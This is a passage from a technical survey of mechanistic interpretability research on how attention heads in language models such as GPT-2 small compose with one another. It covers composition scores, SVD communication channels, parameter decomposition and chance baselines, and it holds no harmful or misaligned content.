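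For name mover 10.0, most pairs contributed almost nothing. Three stood out:

- The repeated name in the query matched the same name in the key at the first "John", and lowered attention there.
- The order of the names in the query interacted with the order in the key at both names.
- The right answer in the query matched the right answer in the key at "Mary", and lowered attention there too.

So head 10.0 attends less to both names because of their identities, and only their order distinguishes them in its attention. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 don't do this. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of both signals on the name movers as a group, and did not find that one signal works partly against the right answer. Makelov and colleagues traced the difference between the heads to head 10.0's inputs. The S-inhibition heads supply its queries with the repeated name and the order, while heads 9.6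 and 9.9, one layer earlier, supply the right answer.

The features also pass a causal test. More than 80% of the time, subtracting one value's feature and adding another's gave the same prediction as inserting the activation from a sentence altered in the same way. But the method finds interactions only between attributes that the researchers thought of, so it can only refine an existing explanation.

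### One circuit per prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid both trained dictionaries and hand-picked attributes by taking directions from W_QK itself. Singular value decomposition splits the score into

x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

and the stream x_i is a sum of outputs from earlier components. Every combination of one component and one direction u_k is therefore a candidate for what made the head attend from i to j. Franco and colleagues estimate how much each candidate adds to the share of attention, then remove the largest ones until the share falls below a threshold. They do the same on the key side, and repeat the process for the earlier heads they find. Since they measure attention after softmax, they take account of competition between positions, which QK attributions leave out.

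The method needs only one run of the model per prompt, so researchers can trace a separate circuit for each prompt. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters, depending on which name came first. Pythia-160M's clusters depended on the wording of the sentence.

Name mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in them. For the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right answer comes first in the sentence, that signal doesn't help, and the circuit relies on more general cues about repeated structure. The head's weights are the same for both kinds of sentence, but averaging over the two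 kinds would hide the difference between the mechanisms.

These descriptions are less certain than the circuits. A language model writes each one from texts where the signal is strong, and a language model also judges whether it fits those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small and 50% in Pythia-160M, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. Their circuits also stop at MLPs because the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

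The researchers found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task grouped first by sentence type and then by language. The circuits for different languages share many heads but partly use different signals, so a head that does the same job in two languages may read different directions in each.

### Heads that contribute whatever the task

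In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) compared real task prompts with controls and found that an activation-weighted match can still be irrelevant to the task. They treat attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, which scores an input against keys and uses the scores to select values. Because the residual stream is a sum, an attention score splits into one term for each earlier component. Adding the same amount to every position's score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so they measure a component's influence by the standard deviation of its term across positions. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, withholding a component's output from later attention layers usually did more damage when this standard deviation was higher. The average rank correlation between the two within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86.

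They then passed credit for a prediction backwards through each head's queries, keys and values, and checked the result against the GPT-2 circuit. For the name movers, the S-inhibition heads appeared in the query ranking every time, with a median rank of 1, and in the key ranking 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This agrees with earlier path patching results, which showed that these heads act through queries. The method also recovered the other two connections they tested, from duplicate-token and induction heads to the values of S-inhibition heads, and from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

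These rankings leave out the model's first layer because its heads rank near the top almost everywhere, which bears on whether alignment implies detection. To test whether these heads contributed to the task, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on sentences with three different names, so that none repeats. The table gives the average share of credit entering the S-inhibition heads, and how often each head appeared among their sources.

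| Earlier head | Credit, task | Credit, control | Appears, task | Appears, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 4.39% | 0.21% | 96.5% | 55.5% |
| 5.5 (induction) | 3.01% | 0.25% | 95.0% | 57.2% |
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | 10.82% | 14.65% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.11 (no role in the circuit) | 13.86% | 14.40% | 100% | 100% |

Heads 3.0 and 5.5 lose nearly all their credit when the prompt has no repeated name. The first-layer heads keep theirs, including head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues had assigned to the circuit. Chen and colleagues compare these first-layer heads to a bias term because they contribute strongly to later heads on any prompt. A large contribution on real text is therefore evidence that a later head is detecting the property of interest only if the contribution changes when that property is absent.

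### Multiple-choice letters in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried to determine what a head's queries and keys represent in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They gave it exam questions with answers labelled A to D. Some heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit.

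They split queries and keys into an average and a deviation from it, which turns the score into four terms:

q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

Terms with the average key k_μ can't distinguish one label from another. Of the other two, only q_δ · k_δ carried significant information about which answer was right. The query therefore specifies a particular label, and the keys identify the labels. The average query doesn't pick out "the correct label" in general. This makes sense because each label comes before its answer in the text, and the model can't pass information backwards.

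The deviations were simple enough that keeping only three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys worked as well as keeping all of them. The keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron. This is partly expected, because four points centred on their average never span more than three dimensions. The result mainly shows that nothing besides the choice among the four labels affects these heads here.

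The obvious interpretation was that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. Lieberum and colleagues tested it by changing the prompts and measuring how well the three dimensions still worked:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
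| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the whole model did poorly |

With random letters, queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were weaker. The heads seem to read a partly general feature for the item's place in the list, along with something specific to the letters A to D. A short label would leave out one or the other, and the researchers found the same trade-off when they tried to describe the heads as computer code.

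Haiku answers multiple-choice questions somewhat differently from Chinchilla, according to Kamath and colleagues. The heads they examined match "correct answer" features in the keys, on tokens from an answer's content up to the start of the next answer. Some of this match comes from the query-side bias, so these heads favour correct answers on any text, and more strongly when the question calls for a choice. In these heads the key marks an option as correct, while in Chinchilla's correct letter heads the query selects the option. The two findings don't conflict, because the models and the heads' places in the circuit differ, but one can't assume that heads with similar functions read similar information.

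### Line breaks in Claude

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the tokens' lengths and represents the total as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, and their QK matrices compare the character count with the line width.

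A rotation can make this comparison, just as it lets a previous-token head find the preceding position. In a simplified version, the model represents a count c and a width w as points on a circle, at the angles θc and θw. If the QK matrix includes a rotation by θd, the score is

cos(θ(w − c − d))

which is highest when the line is d characters short of its full width. Without the rotation, the head would respond most when the line is exactly full, which is too late to leave room for deciding about the next word. For this comparison the useful description of W_QK is a rotation, and no single entry in a table of features would reveal it.

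A dictionary still captures the curve, but splits it into features that each cover a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues liken these features to place cells, the neurons in an animal's brain that respond to particular locations. A list of QK attributions would thus spread one comparison over many pairs of features. Labels may not help readers reassemble it. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, reports that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

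### The price of using real inputs

The main advantage of the weights is that they cover every text, and adding activations gives this up. Lieberum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the exact kind of prompts they tested, although they saw the same results on an artificial multiple-choice dataset. Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does on the prompt under study, and don't expect it to do only that on other texts.

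The choice of dictionary can also change the findings. Makelov and colleagues got less sparse and less interpretable patterns when they calculated their features in other ways. They also trained sparse autoencoders on head 10.0's queries, which contain both the right answer and the repeated name. Removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the autoencoders learned many features for the right answer and few for the repeated name, apparently because the right answer's vectors are slightly longer. When the researchers shortened those vectors, more features for the repeated name appeared. A list of attributions based on the original dictionary would have mostly left out the repeated name, even though the head responds to it.

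Franco and colleagues would reply that studying one prompt at a time is an advantage when a head reads different signals on different prompts, as head 9.9 does. A single description of that head for all sentences would have missed the differences. The weight factor f_a^T W_QK f_c is the same on every text, so a finding from one prompt also predicts what the head will do wherever the same two features are active. An informal test supported this kind of prediction for the concordance heads, which turned out to check sums as well as the colors of fruit.

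Chen and colleagues see their graph as a way to find routes that interventions should then test. They also admit that they relied heavily on control sentences to separate signal from bias, and that some tasks offer no such control. For example, one task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and they had no matching sentence without the task.

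## The case for dividing the matrices into smaller parts first

Name mover 9.9 receives different signals on different kinds of sentence, and the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helps to complete acronyms. If one head does several jobs, a single score for the match between its whole matrix and an earlier head's output combines those jobs. Running the model on real inputs can separate them, but only for the texts tested. On the third view, researchers should divide the matrices themselves and look for alignment between the parts.

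### One direction at a time

Singular value decomposition offers a ready-made division of an earlier head's OV matrix into terms σ_k u_k v_k^T. We can put a single term into the composition score in place of the whole head. The strength σ_k then cancels:

score_k = ‖M σ_k u_k v_k^T‖ / (‖M‖ × σ_k) = ‖M u_k‖ / ‖M‖

M is again the later head's matrix. The score now measures how strongly the later head responds to one direction, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes along it.

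Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tried this in *Talking Heads*. They took pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already connected through path patching, with an example of each kind of composition. The ordinary composition score was little help, because the known pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with random heads. Dividing the earlier head into its 64 components gave a clearer result for two of the three kinds:

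| Earlier head | Later head | Composition | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition (such as 8.6) | Name mover 9.9 | Q | One |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 | S-inhibition heads | V | Two |
| Previous-token 4.11 | Induction 5.5 | K | None |

In head 8.6, component 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average component. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. Merullo and colleagues call these narrow connections communication channels, a term from Elhage and colleagues.

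They don't find such a channel into the induction head's keys, plausibly because the signal it needs takes many dimensions. An induction head has to match any token with itself, so the previous-token head must pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before. Indicating whether a name came first or second takes only one dimension. A search for single outlying directions will tend to find simple signals like that and miss those that need many dimensions.

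Yamagiwa and colleagues get clearer results without dividing heads at all. Their projection kernel compares the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional space that another reads from:

PK = cos²θ_1 + cos²θ_2 + … + cos²θ_64

The angles θ_1 to θ_64 measure how far apart the two spaces are, starting with the pair of directions that match best. The kernel ranges from 0 to 64 and does not account for how strongly each head weights its directions. In GPT-2 small, it is high between S-inhibition head 8.10 and name mover 9.6. It is also high between previous-token heads and induction heads, where comparing singular directions had revealed nothing unusual. Previous-token head 4.11 also scores highly with many other later heads, so the match is not specific to induction. Still, the result suggests that the composition score is noisy partly because it gives more weight to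 a few strong directions, and not only because a whole head is the wrong unit.

### Editing the channels

A high composition score in the weights doesn't show that the model uses the channel. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score for the indirect-object task as name mover 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". They then set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt W_O and W_V from what remained, and ran the model with the edited weights. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

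These drops are modest, but each edit changed only one of the four heads that contribute to the inhibition. A second test kept one component per S-inhibition head and removed the other 63. Keeping the components that best match the name mover lowered the inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping those with the largest singular values lowered it to 0.04. A head's strongest direction may therefore have little to do with the connection under study, and looking only at the largest singular values would have missed this one.

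The researchers next replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one singular vector. They tested this on 200 sentences, half with the right answer first and half with the repeated name first. Moving in one direction along component 1 of head 8.10 made the name mover avoid whichever name came first, and the opposite direction made it avoid whichever came second. The vector came from the weights, so it carried no information about the names in the sentence. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly signal position, and shows that a single line in the residual stream can carry such a signal.

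Editing the duplicate-token channel could also control the name mover. Adding a vector from the plane spanned by head 3.0's two outlying components, at one name's position, changed which name the model inhibited. Using random heads or other components did not have these effects.

Changing attention is not the same as changing the answer, and Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching a small subspace can produce misleading effects. *Talking Heads* therefore compares the inhibition channels with results from that earlier work:

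| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Model switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues' baseline | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition channels found in the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| A direction optimised for this task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The channels found in the weights came fairly close to a direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised on the task. This is good evidence that the weights reveal a main route for choosing the name.

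### A list that outgrows its channel

On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads often attend from the commas in a list to earlier items, apparently to avoid repeating them. Merullo and colleagues designed a "laundry list" task to test how many items this mechanism can handle. Each prompt lists some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for every list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small tends to choose the last object whether or not it is the missing one, and does worse as the lists get longer.

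When the list had more than two objects, changing one component could only steer the name mover to the first or last of them. The researchers then varied the main components of three S-inhibition heads together, testing 21 values for each. In this three-dimensional space, each position in the list had its own region, where the name mover attended mostly to the object in that position. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

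Setting the three components to a region that suits the correct answer's position in the list raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, the same as the unmodified model achieves with four. The method can't repair the model in practice because it requires knowing where the answer is, but it shows that the model could use the channel better than it does. The gains shrink on long lists, as one would expect if the channel has limited capacity. Larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) also struggle with long lists, though the researchers did not test whether they use the same mechanism.

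### From a channel to a function

Merullo and colleagues started from connections they already knew from earlier studies, and they name this reliance as a limitation. They also tested whether they could find connections without it, by searching the weights for other heads that match one S-inhibition component. Heads from the known circuit stood out more than they had with whole matrices. They judged this by eye and describe the approach as preliminary.

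They then looked for unknown inputs to name mover 9.9. Component 0 of head 8.3 had the highest score, but its function is still unclear. It doesn't copy tokens, and removing it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. In constructed sentences, head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suit the current verb, such as "pork" for "eating", and about 5% to nouns that don't. The researchers guessed that it directs the name mover's attention to relevant words. But when they added the component's output to the stream, the name mover's attention to the tokens that head 8.3 attends to rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the increase was not consistent.

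The method has some support beyond GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, an S-inhibition head passes information to a name mover head mainly through one component. However, Merullo and colleagues could not calculate Q- and K-composition scores for models with rotary position encoding. This encoding rotates queries and keys before their dot product is taken, so no single W_QK applies at every distance between tokens.

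### Do singular vectors match features?

Even a working channel need not correspond to a feature, because features can overlap and singular vectors can't. Take a head that matches "a person comes next" (p) with "first name" (f), and "a place comes next" (q) with "city" (c). All four are unit vectors, p and q are perpendicular, and f and c overlap with a dot product of 0.6. The head's QK matrix is p f^T + q c^T, but we can also write it like this:

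p f^T + q c^T = ½ (p + q)(f + c)^T + ½ (p − q)(f − c)^T

Both sides are the same matrix. SVD gives the right-hand side, because p + q is perpendicular to p − q, and f + c to f − c. The first pair of singular vectors matches "a person or a place comes next" with "a first name or a city", and the second pair captures the contrast between the two cases. The first key-side singular vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both "first name" and "city", so its high similarity with "first name" doesn't mean it represents that feature alone.

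Even if f and c were perpendicular, SVD would recover them reliably only if the head also weighted the two pairs differently. The matches reported in "Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features" show that these conditions can hold, but a researcher still has to check that a singular vector represents a single feature before treating it as a feature.

The inhibition channel probably suits SVD well because its signal is already a contrast between the first name and the second. But in longer lists, each position corresponded to a region spanning several components rather than a single vector.

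### Dropping the requirement that parts be perpendicular

Parameter decomposition also writes a matrix as a sum of terms u_c v_c^T, but the terms need not be perpendicular and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. This allows for overlapping features, but it also means that infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs another way to choose between them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a sum in which the model needs only a few terms on any given input. They call the terms subcomponents.

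Training works roughly as follows:

1. Start with many subcomponents for every weight matrix, plus a leftover term that makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.
2. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it can't).
3. Weaken the subcomponents by different amounts, but never below their estimated importance. Choose some of these amounts at random and others adversarially, to do as much damage as possible.
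4. Adjust the subcomponents and the estimates so that the model's predictions change little, while as few subcomponents as possible count as important. An extra penalty discourages subcomponents that are important too often.

Step 3 must also test removing only some of the unimportant subcomponents, because two of them might cancel each other out. Removing both would then do no harm, but removing either one alone would. This stricter test also stops the method from creating a separate subcomponent for each training text, since those left in place would interfere with one another.

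Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average 205 were important at any position. In a separate check, they varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which replace parts of a model with wider and sparser imitations, used more units whenever more were available. The stable count suggests that the number of subcomponents in use reflects something about the model and not just the researchers' settings.

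The subcomponents also give reason to doubt that the attention head is the right unit. In the layer that the researchers studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent belonged to more than one head. A head can do several jobs, some of them only in part, so it can be both too large and too small a unit.

### Queries and keys in pairs

Once W_Q and W_K are sums of subcomponents, multiplying them out turns W_QK into a sum over pairs. Let c number the query subcomponents and d the key subcomponents. Leaving out the leftover terms and the usual scaling, the score in one head is

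x_i^T W_QK x_j = Σ_c Σ_d (x_i · v_c) (u_c^T R u_d) (v_d · x_j)

Here u_c and u_d are the portions that write into this head's queries and keys, and R is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. Unlike the composition scores in *Talking Heads*, this handles rotary position encoding, because it has a separate value for each distance.

The middle factor depends only on the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply it by the lengths of v_c and v_d to get what they call the static interaction strength. The complete term also depends on how much of v_c and v_d the stream contains, so it gives the pair's contribution on a particular text.

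The static measure uses data only to choose each subcomponent's sign. Reversing the signs of both u_c and v_c leaves the subcomponent unchanged, so the weights don't determine which sign to treat as active. The measure uses the sign that the subcomponent usually has on text where it is important.

They found 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use in the layer, or 720 possible pairs. Four of the pairs they describe are:

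| Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|
| Active on nearly every token | Active on nearly every token | Attends to recent tokens, especially the previous one |
| The same | Punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words | Attends to earlier boundaries in the text |
| "Is", "seems" and similar verbs | "It" | Links phrases such as "it is" |
| The same | "There", "here" and "it" | Links phrases such as "there is" |

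Removing the first pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents made no distinguishable difference. The static strengths had already suggested this pair, since its interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

The verb subcomponent can respond to a feature without the head using it. It responds strongly to "is" almost anywhere, but it usually becomes important only if a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier, so that a key can match the query. The detector is also crude, because an "is" can match an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

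Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a match between layers in "< u , v >", where the model has to use information about the opening bracket to predict the closing one. At "v", one layer's attention output feeds a query subcomponent in the next layer, which matches keys at "<" that respond to opening brackets and similar symbols. The query's main input from the earlier attention layer comes from a subcomponent that is active on markup and code, with a smaller contribution from one that is active while an angle bracket is open, so it responds to more than a simple "bracket open" signal. Removing the later layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised the probability of other closing brackets. The links between subcomponents are estimated from gradients, and these estimates can be wrong about how much one subcomponent affects another.

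### How much the subcomponents leave out

The subcomponents reproduce the small model well when all of them are present, and less well when only the important ones remain:

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Share of training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover terms | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
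| Unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row means that the reduced model predicts text only as well as the original did after 12% of its training, though the differences in loss look small. The adversarial test exposes a bigger weakness. Optimising for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents shifted the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations can severely damage the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, because an adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they consider the present level too low and don't know how much would be enough.

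For example, in "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 when they removed everything else. These form a neat explanation in which one path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward and another makes a pronoun more likely after "lost". But when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Even with a set of 150 subcomponents chosen to withstand such tests, it fell to 0.443. The six are enough to produce the answer, but the model uses many more. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the earlier work on circuits has the same problem.

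### Tying the parts to features

A weight matrix can be split into a sum of small parts in many ways, and the weights don't indicate which of those parts the model uses. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore learns the parts and a set of features together. A sparse autoencoder splits the residual stream into features, and each feature switches one part of the matrix on or off. The active parts must reproduce the matrix's output, and the features must reproduce the stream. Training on each matrix's own output avoids working backwards from the model's final predictions, which is difficult in deep models.

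To find connections between an earlier component c and a later component d, they calculate

interaction = (average of c's activation when d is on) × (u_c · v_d)

The average includes zeros where d is inactive. The dot product measures how well the two components' weights align, and the other factor measures whether the components are active together. Two perfectly aligned components that are never active on the same text would therefore score zero. Query-key pairs need a different formula because neither component feeds into the other.

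Cao and colleagues tested the components by asking a language model to pick out the intruder among five text samples, where a component was active in the other four. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Matrix | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output | 57% | 22% |

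The older method may do better with other settings, since its inventors developed it on a much smaller model. Filtering out weak activations raised its score to 53% in GPT-2, but the score stayed close to chance in the two larger models. The comparison covers one matrix per model, none of them a query or key matrix.

Edits to the weights gave mixed results. When Cao and colleagues deleted components linked to one feature in Qwen3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components. But that feature still accounted for only about 5% of the total change across all features.

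They also applied the method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components in total, and looked for the indirect-object circuit. Training involved no information about the circuit, although the researchers knew from Wang and colleagues which heads to inspect. On the sentence about Mary and John, they found the following:

- One output component in duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names and tokens, and one in head 5.5 responds to induction patterns.
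- Both are among the strongest inputs to two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6. These respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones.
- A query-key pair in head 8.6 directs its attention to the second "John". Deleting this pair from the weights greatly reduced that attention.
- Head 8.6's output components feed the queries of the name movers and negative name movers.

This agrees with the original circuit and begins to fill in the weight analysis that Wang and colleagues had not had time to do. The account of induction is less complete. In head 5.5, the method found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names, and removing the pair suppressed the induction pattern. But in "When Mary and John went to the store, John", both "and" and "went" follow a name, so the pair can't explain why the head attends to "went" in particular. Cao and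 colleagues acknowledge that the component is too coarse, since the mechanism needs something like "token after John". They also only partly understand several components with similar behavior, and suggest that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

### Does this still count as reading the weights?

Weights were originally attractive because they don't depend on anyone's choice of text. SVD keeps this advantage, but both forms of parameter decomposition lose some of it because they are trained on text. If the model has a mechanism for a kind of text missing from that training data, nothing in the training gives that mechanism its own component.

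Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents and leftover terms always add up to the original weights, so the decomposition keeps even the parts that the method fails to label. Cao and colleagues left out this condition because it often made the results worse when they tried it on related methods. Their components only have to reproduce what the matrix does on the training text, and could in principle do so in a different way from the model.

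SVD also depends on outside choices. It ranks directions by size, which was a poor guide to what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and Merullo and colleagues needed an already known circuit and real sentences to learn what their channels meant. Using data to choose the parts introduces that dependence earlier, but it gives researchers parts they can delete from the weights to test a prediction, including on texts not used in training. So far, the largest model decomposed in full in these two papers is GPT-2 small. In Qwen3-8B, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one output matrix, which is not enough to trace a match between one layer's output and a later head's queries or keys.

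## How much alignment is more than chance?

All three views start from a match between two sets of weights, but even random weights match to some degree. Anyone who reads a head's function directly from its weights needs to know what score two unrelated heads would get. This baseline matters less to researchers who use scores only to decide where to intervene, since following a false lead wastes one experiment. But they too can overlook a real connection if its score looks like chance.

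### The chance level

Yamagiwa and colleagues write the square of the composition score as a sum over pairs of singular directions:

score² = Σ_i Σ_j q_i p_j (v_i · u_j)²

The earlier head writes along the directions u_j, and the later head's matrix reads along the directions v_i. The numbers p_j and q_i are the shares of each matrix's total squared strength that lie along u_j and v_i respectively, so each set adds up to 1.

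Suppose we rotate the earlier head's output at random. Each u_j is now a random unit vector in d dimensions. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The same holds along any v_i, so every (v_i · u_j)² averages 1/d. Since the shares add up to 1,

average score² = 1/d

A typical chance score is therefore 1/√d, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

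The average score of random pairs doesn't depend on how a head distributes its strength across directions, but the spread does. If both matrices weight 64 directions evenly, nearly all random pairs score between 0.035 and 0.037. If a single direction dominates each matrix, about one random pair in 20 scores above 0.07.

The table shows how much a real connection between two heads would add to their alignment. We assume both heads are the size of those in GPT-2 small and are random except for what they share. They weight their directions evenly, apart from the shared direction in the second and fourth rows.

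| What the two heads share | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 |
| One direction with half the average squared strength | 0.037 |
| One direction with average squared strength | 0.039 |
| One direction with a tenth of each matrix's squared strength | 0.105 |
| All 64 directions | 0.125 |

For the third row, the shared direction contributes 1/64 × 1/64 to the squared score. The other 63 directions of each head lie in the remaining 767 dimensions and contribute (63/64)² / 767. The sum is 0.0015, so the score is its square root, 0.039.

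A perfect one-dimensional channel can thus be almost undetectable from the score. Among random heads with even strengths, a score of 0.039 would still stand out, because their scores hardly vary. Trained heads have very uneven strengths, so a difference of 0.003 is hard to distinguish from the other variation. A low score therefore doesn't show that the later head reads nothing from the earlier one, which is why "Talking Heads" had to test single components to find the inhibition channel. A high score may also come from one strong direction and give little information about the other 63.

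### The error in the 2021 figure

The mistake in Elhage and colleagues' composition figure shows how much results depend on the exact measure. Their software moved the last matrix of a product to the front, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm.

For K-composition, with W_Q and W_K from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one, the two calculations were:

- Intended: ‖W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V‖
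- Computed: ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T‖, or another rotation of the same product

Both contain W_K W_O, which compares what the earlier head writes with what the later head's keys read. The second also puts W_V next to W_Q^T, so it is large only if the earlier head also reads from the directions that the later head's queries read.

An induction head needs both matches, because the copied token in its key has to be comparable with the current token in its query. In the small example with tokens A and B, dimensions 1 and 2 hold the current token and dimensions 3 and 4 hold the copy of the previous one. Compare the induction head with a head whose queries read the copy instead, so that it looks for positions that follow the same token as the current position does:

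| Later head's queries read | Intended score | Mistaken score | Sum of the diagonal of W_QK W_OV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current token (induction) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| The previous token | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Here the mistaken score uses the same denominator as the intended one. Both heads read everything the earlier head writes, so K-composition is equally strong in both. Only the mistaken score distinguishes the induction head, which explains why induction heads stood out so clearly in the original figure. Elhage and colleagues remark that they had "implicitly computed something quite interesting".

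The corrected figure also shows links that the mistaken score had hidden, mainly from the first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original figure showed only one first-layer head involved in any composition, which made the model look simpler than it is.

### What different measures pick up

Other researchers have deliberately chosen measures that separate these questions. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) applies a diagonal score to first-layer OV and second-layer QK matrices. The score measures how strong the diagonal entries of W_QK W_OV are. It can distinguish an induction head from another head with equally strong K-composition, as the last column of the table shows.

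The same paper also uses a subspace matching score, which takes the strongest singular directions of each matrix and finds the closest match between any two directions in the spaces they span, one from each space. This largely avoids dilution, but its chance level is much higher. For two random 64-dimensional spaces in 768 dimensions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.55 because there are so many possible pairs of directions.

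| Measure | What it measures | Two random heads | The same heads with one shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | Overall match, weighted by strength | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Projection kernel | Overlap of the two spaces, ignoring strength | 5.3 out of 64 | 6.2 out of 64 |
| Best match | Cosine of the closest pair of directions | 0.55 | 1 |

So a cosine of 0.5 would be unremarkable for the best match and extraordinary for two directions chosen in advance.

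Bushnaq and colleagues compare heads' OV matrices by treating the space that a head reads from or writes to as an ellipsoid. The singular vectors are its axes, with longer axes for stronger directions. They measure how well two heads' ellipsoids overlap. They also compare the OV matrices directly, because two heads can read from the same space and write to the same space but connect inputs to outputs differently, and measuring overlap alone would not reveal that difference.

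### Why random matrices are a weak control

The chance level of 1/√d assumes that heads could use any direction in the stream equally well, which isn't true of trained models. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, especially in wide models. If two otherwise unrelated heads both kept to the same 200 of 768 dimensions, they would typically score 1/√200, or 0.071, which is about twice the chance level for 768 dimensions.

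Activations are also far from random. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured the output of an early attention layer in Llama-2-7B at the second half of words split in two. Outputs for words with different first halves had an average cosine similarity of 0.74. For random vectors with the same number of dimensions, the average would be zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016. For three individual heads in that layer, the similarity was between 0.14 and 0.23. A large part of the layer's output is apparently the same for every word, so a high similarity needn't reflect anything about the words being compared.

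The composition score leaves this out because the Frobenius norm measures a matrix's average effect on inputs spread evenly over all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this among the score's weaknesses. They compare their kernel with a formula for random spaces, which gives a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11 for GPT-2 small. Kernels between output weights and later query, key or value weights differ strongly from this reference, but even the kernels that fit it best have a noticeably different spread. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests based on the formula and would prefer a baseline built from the observed weights.

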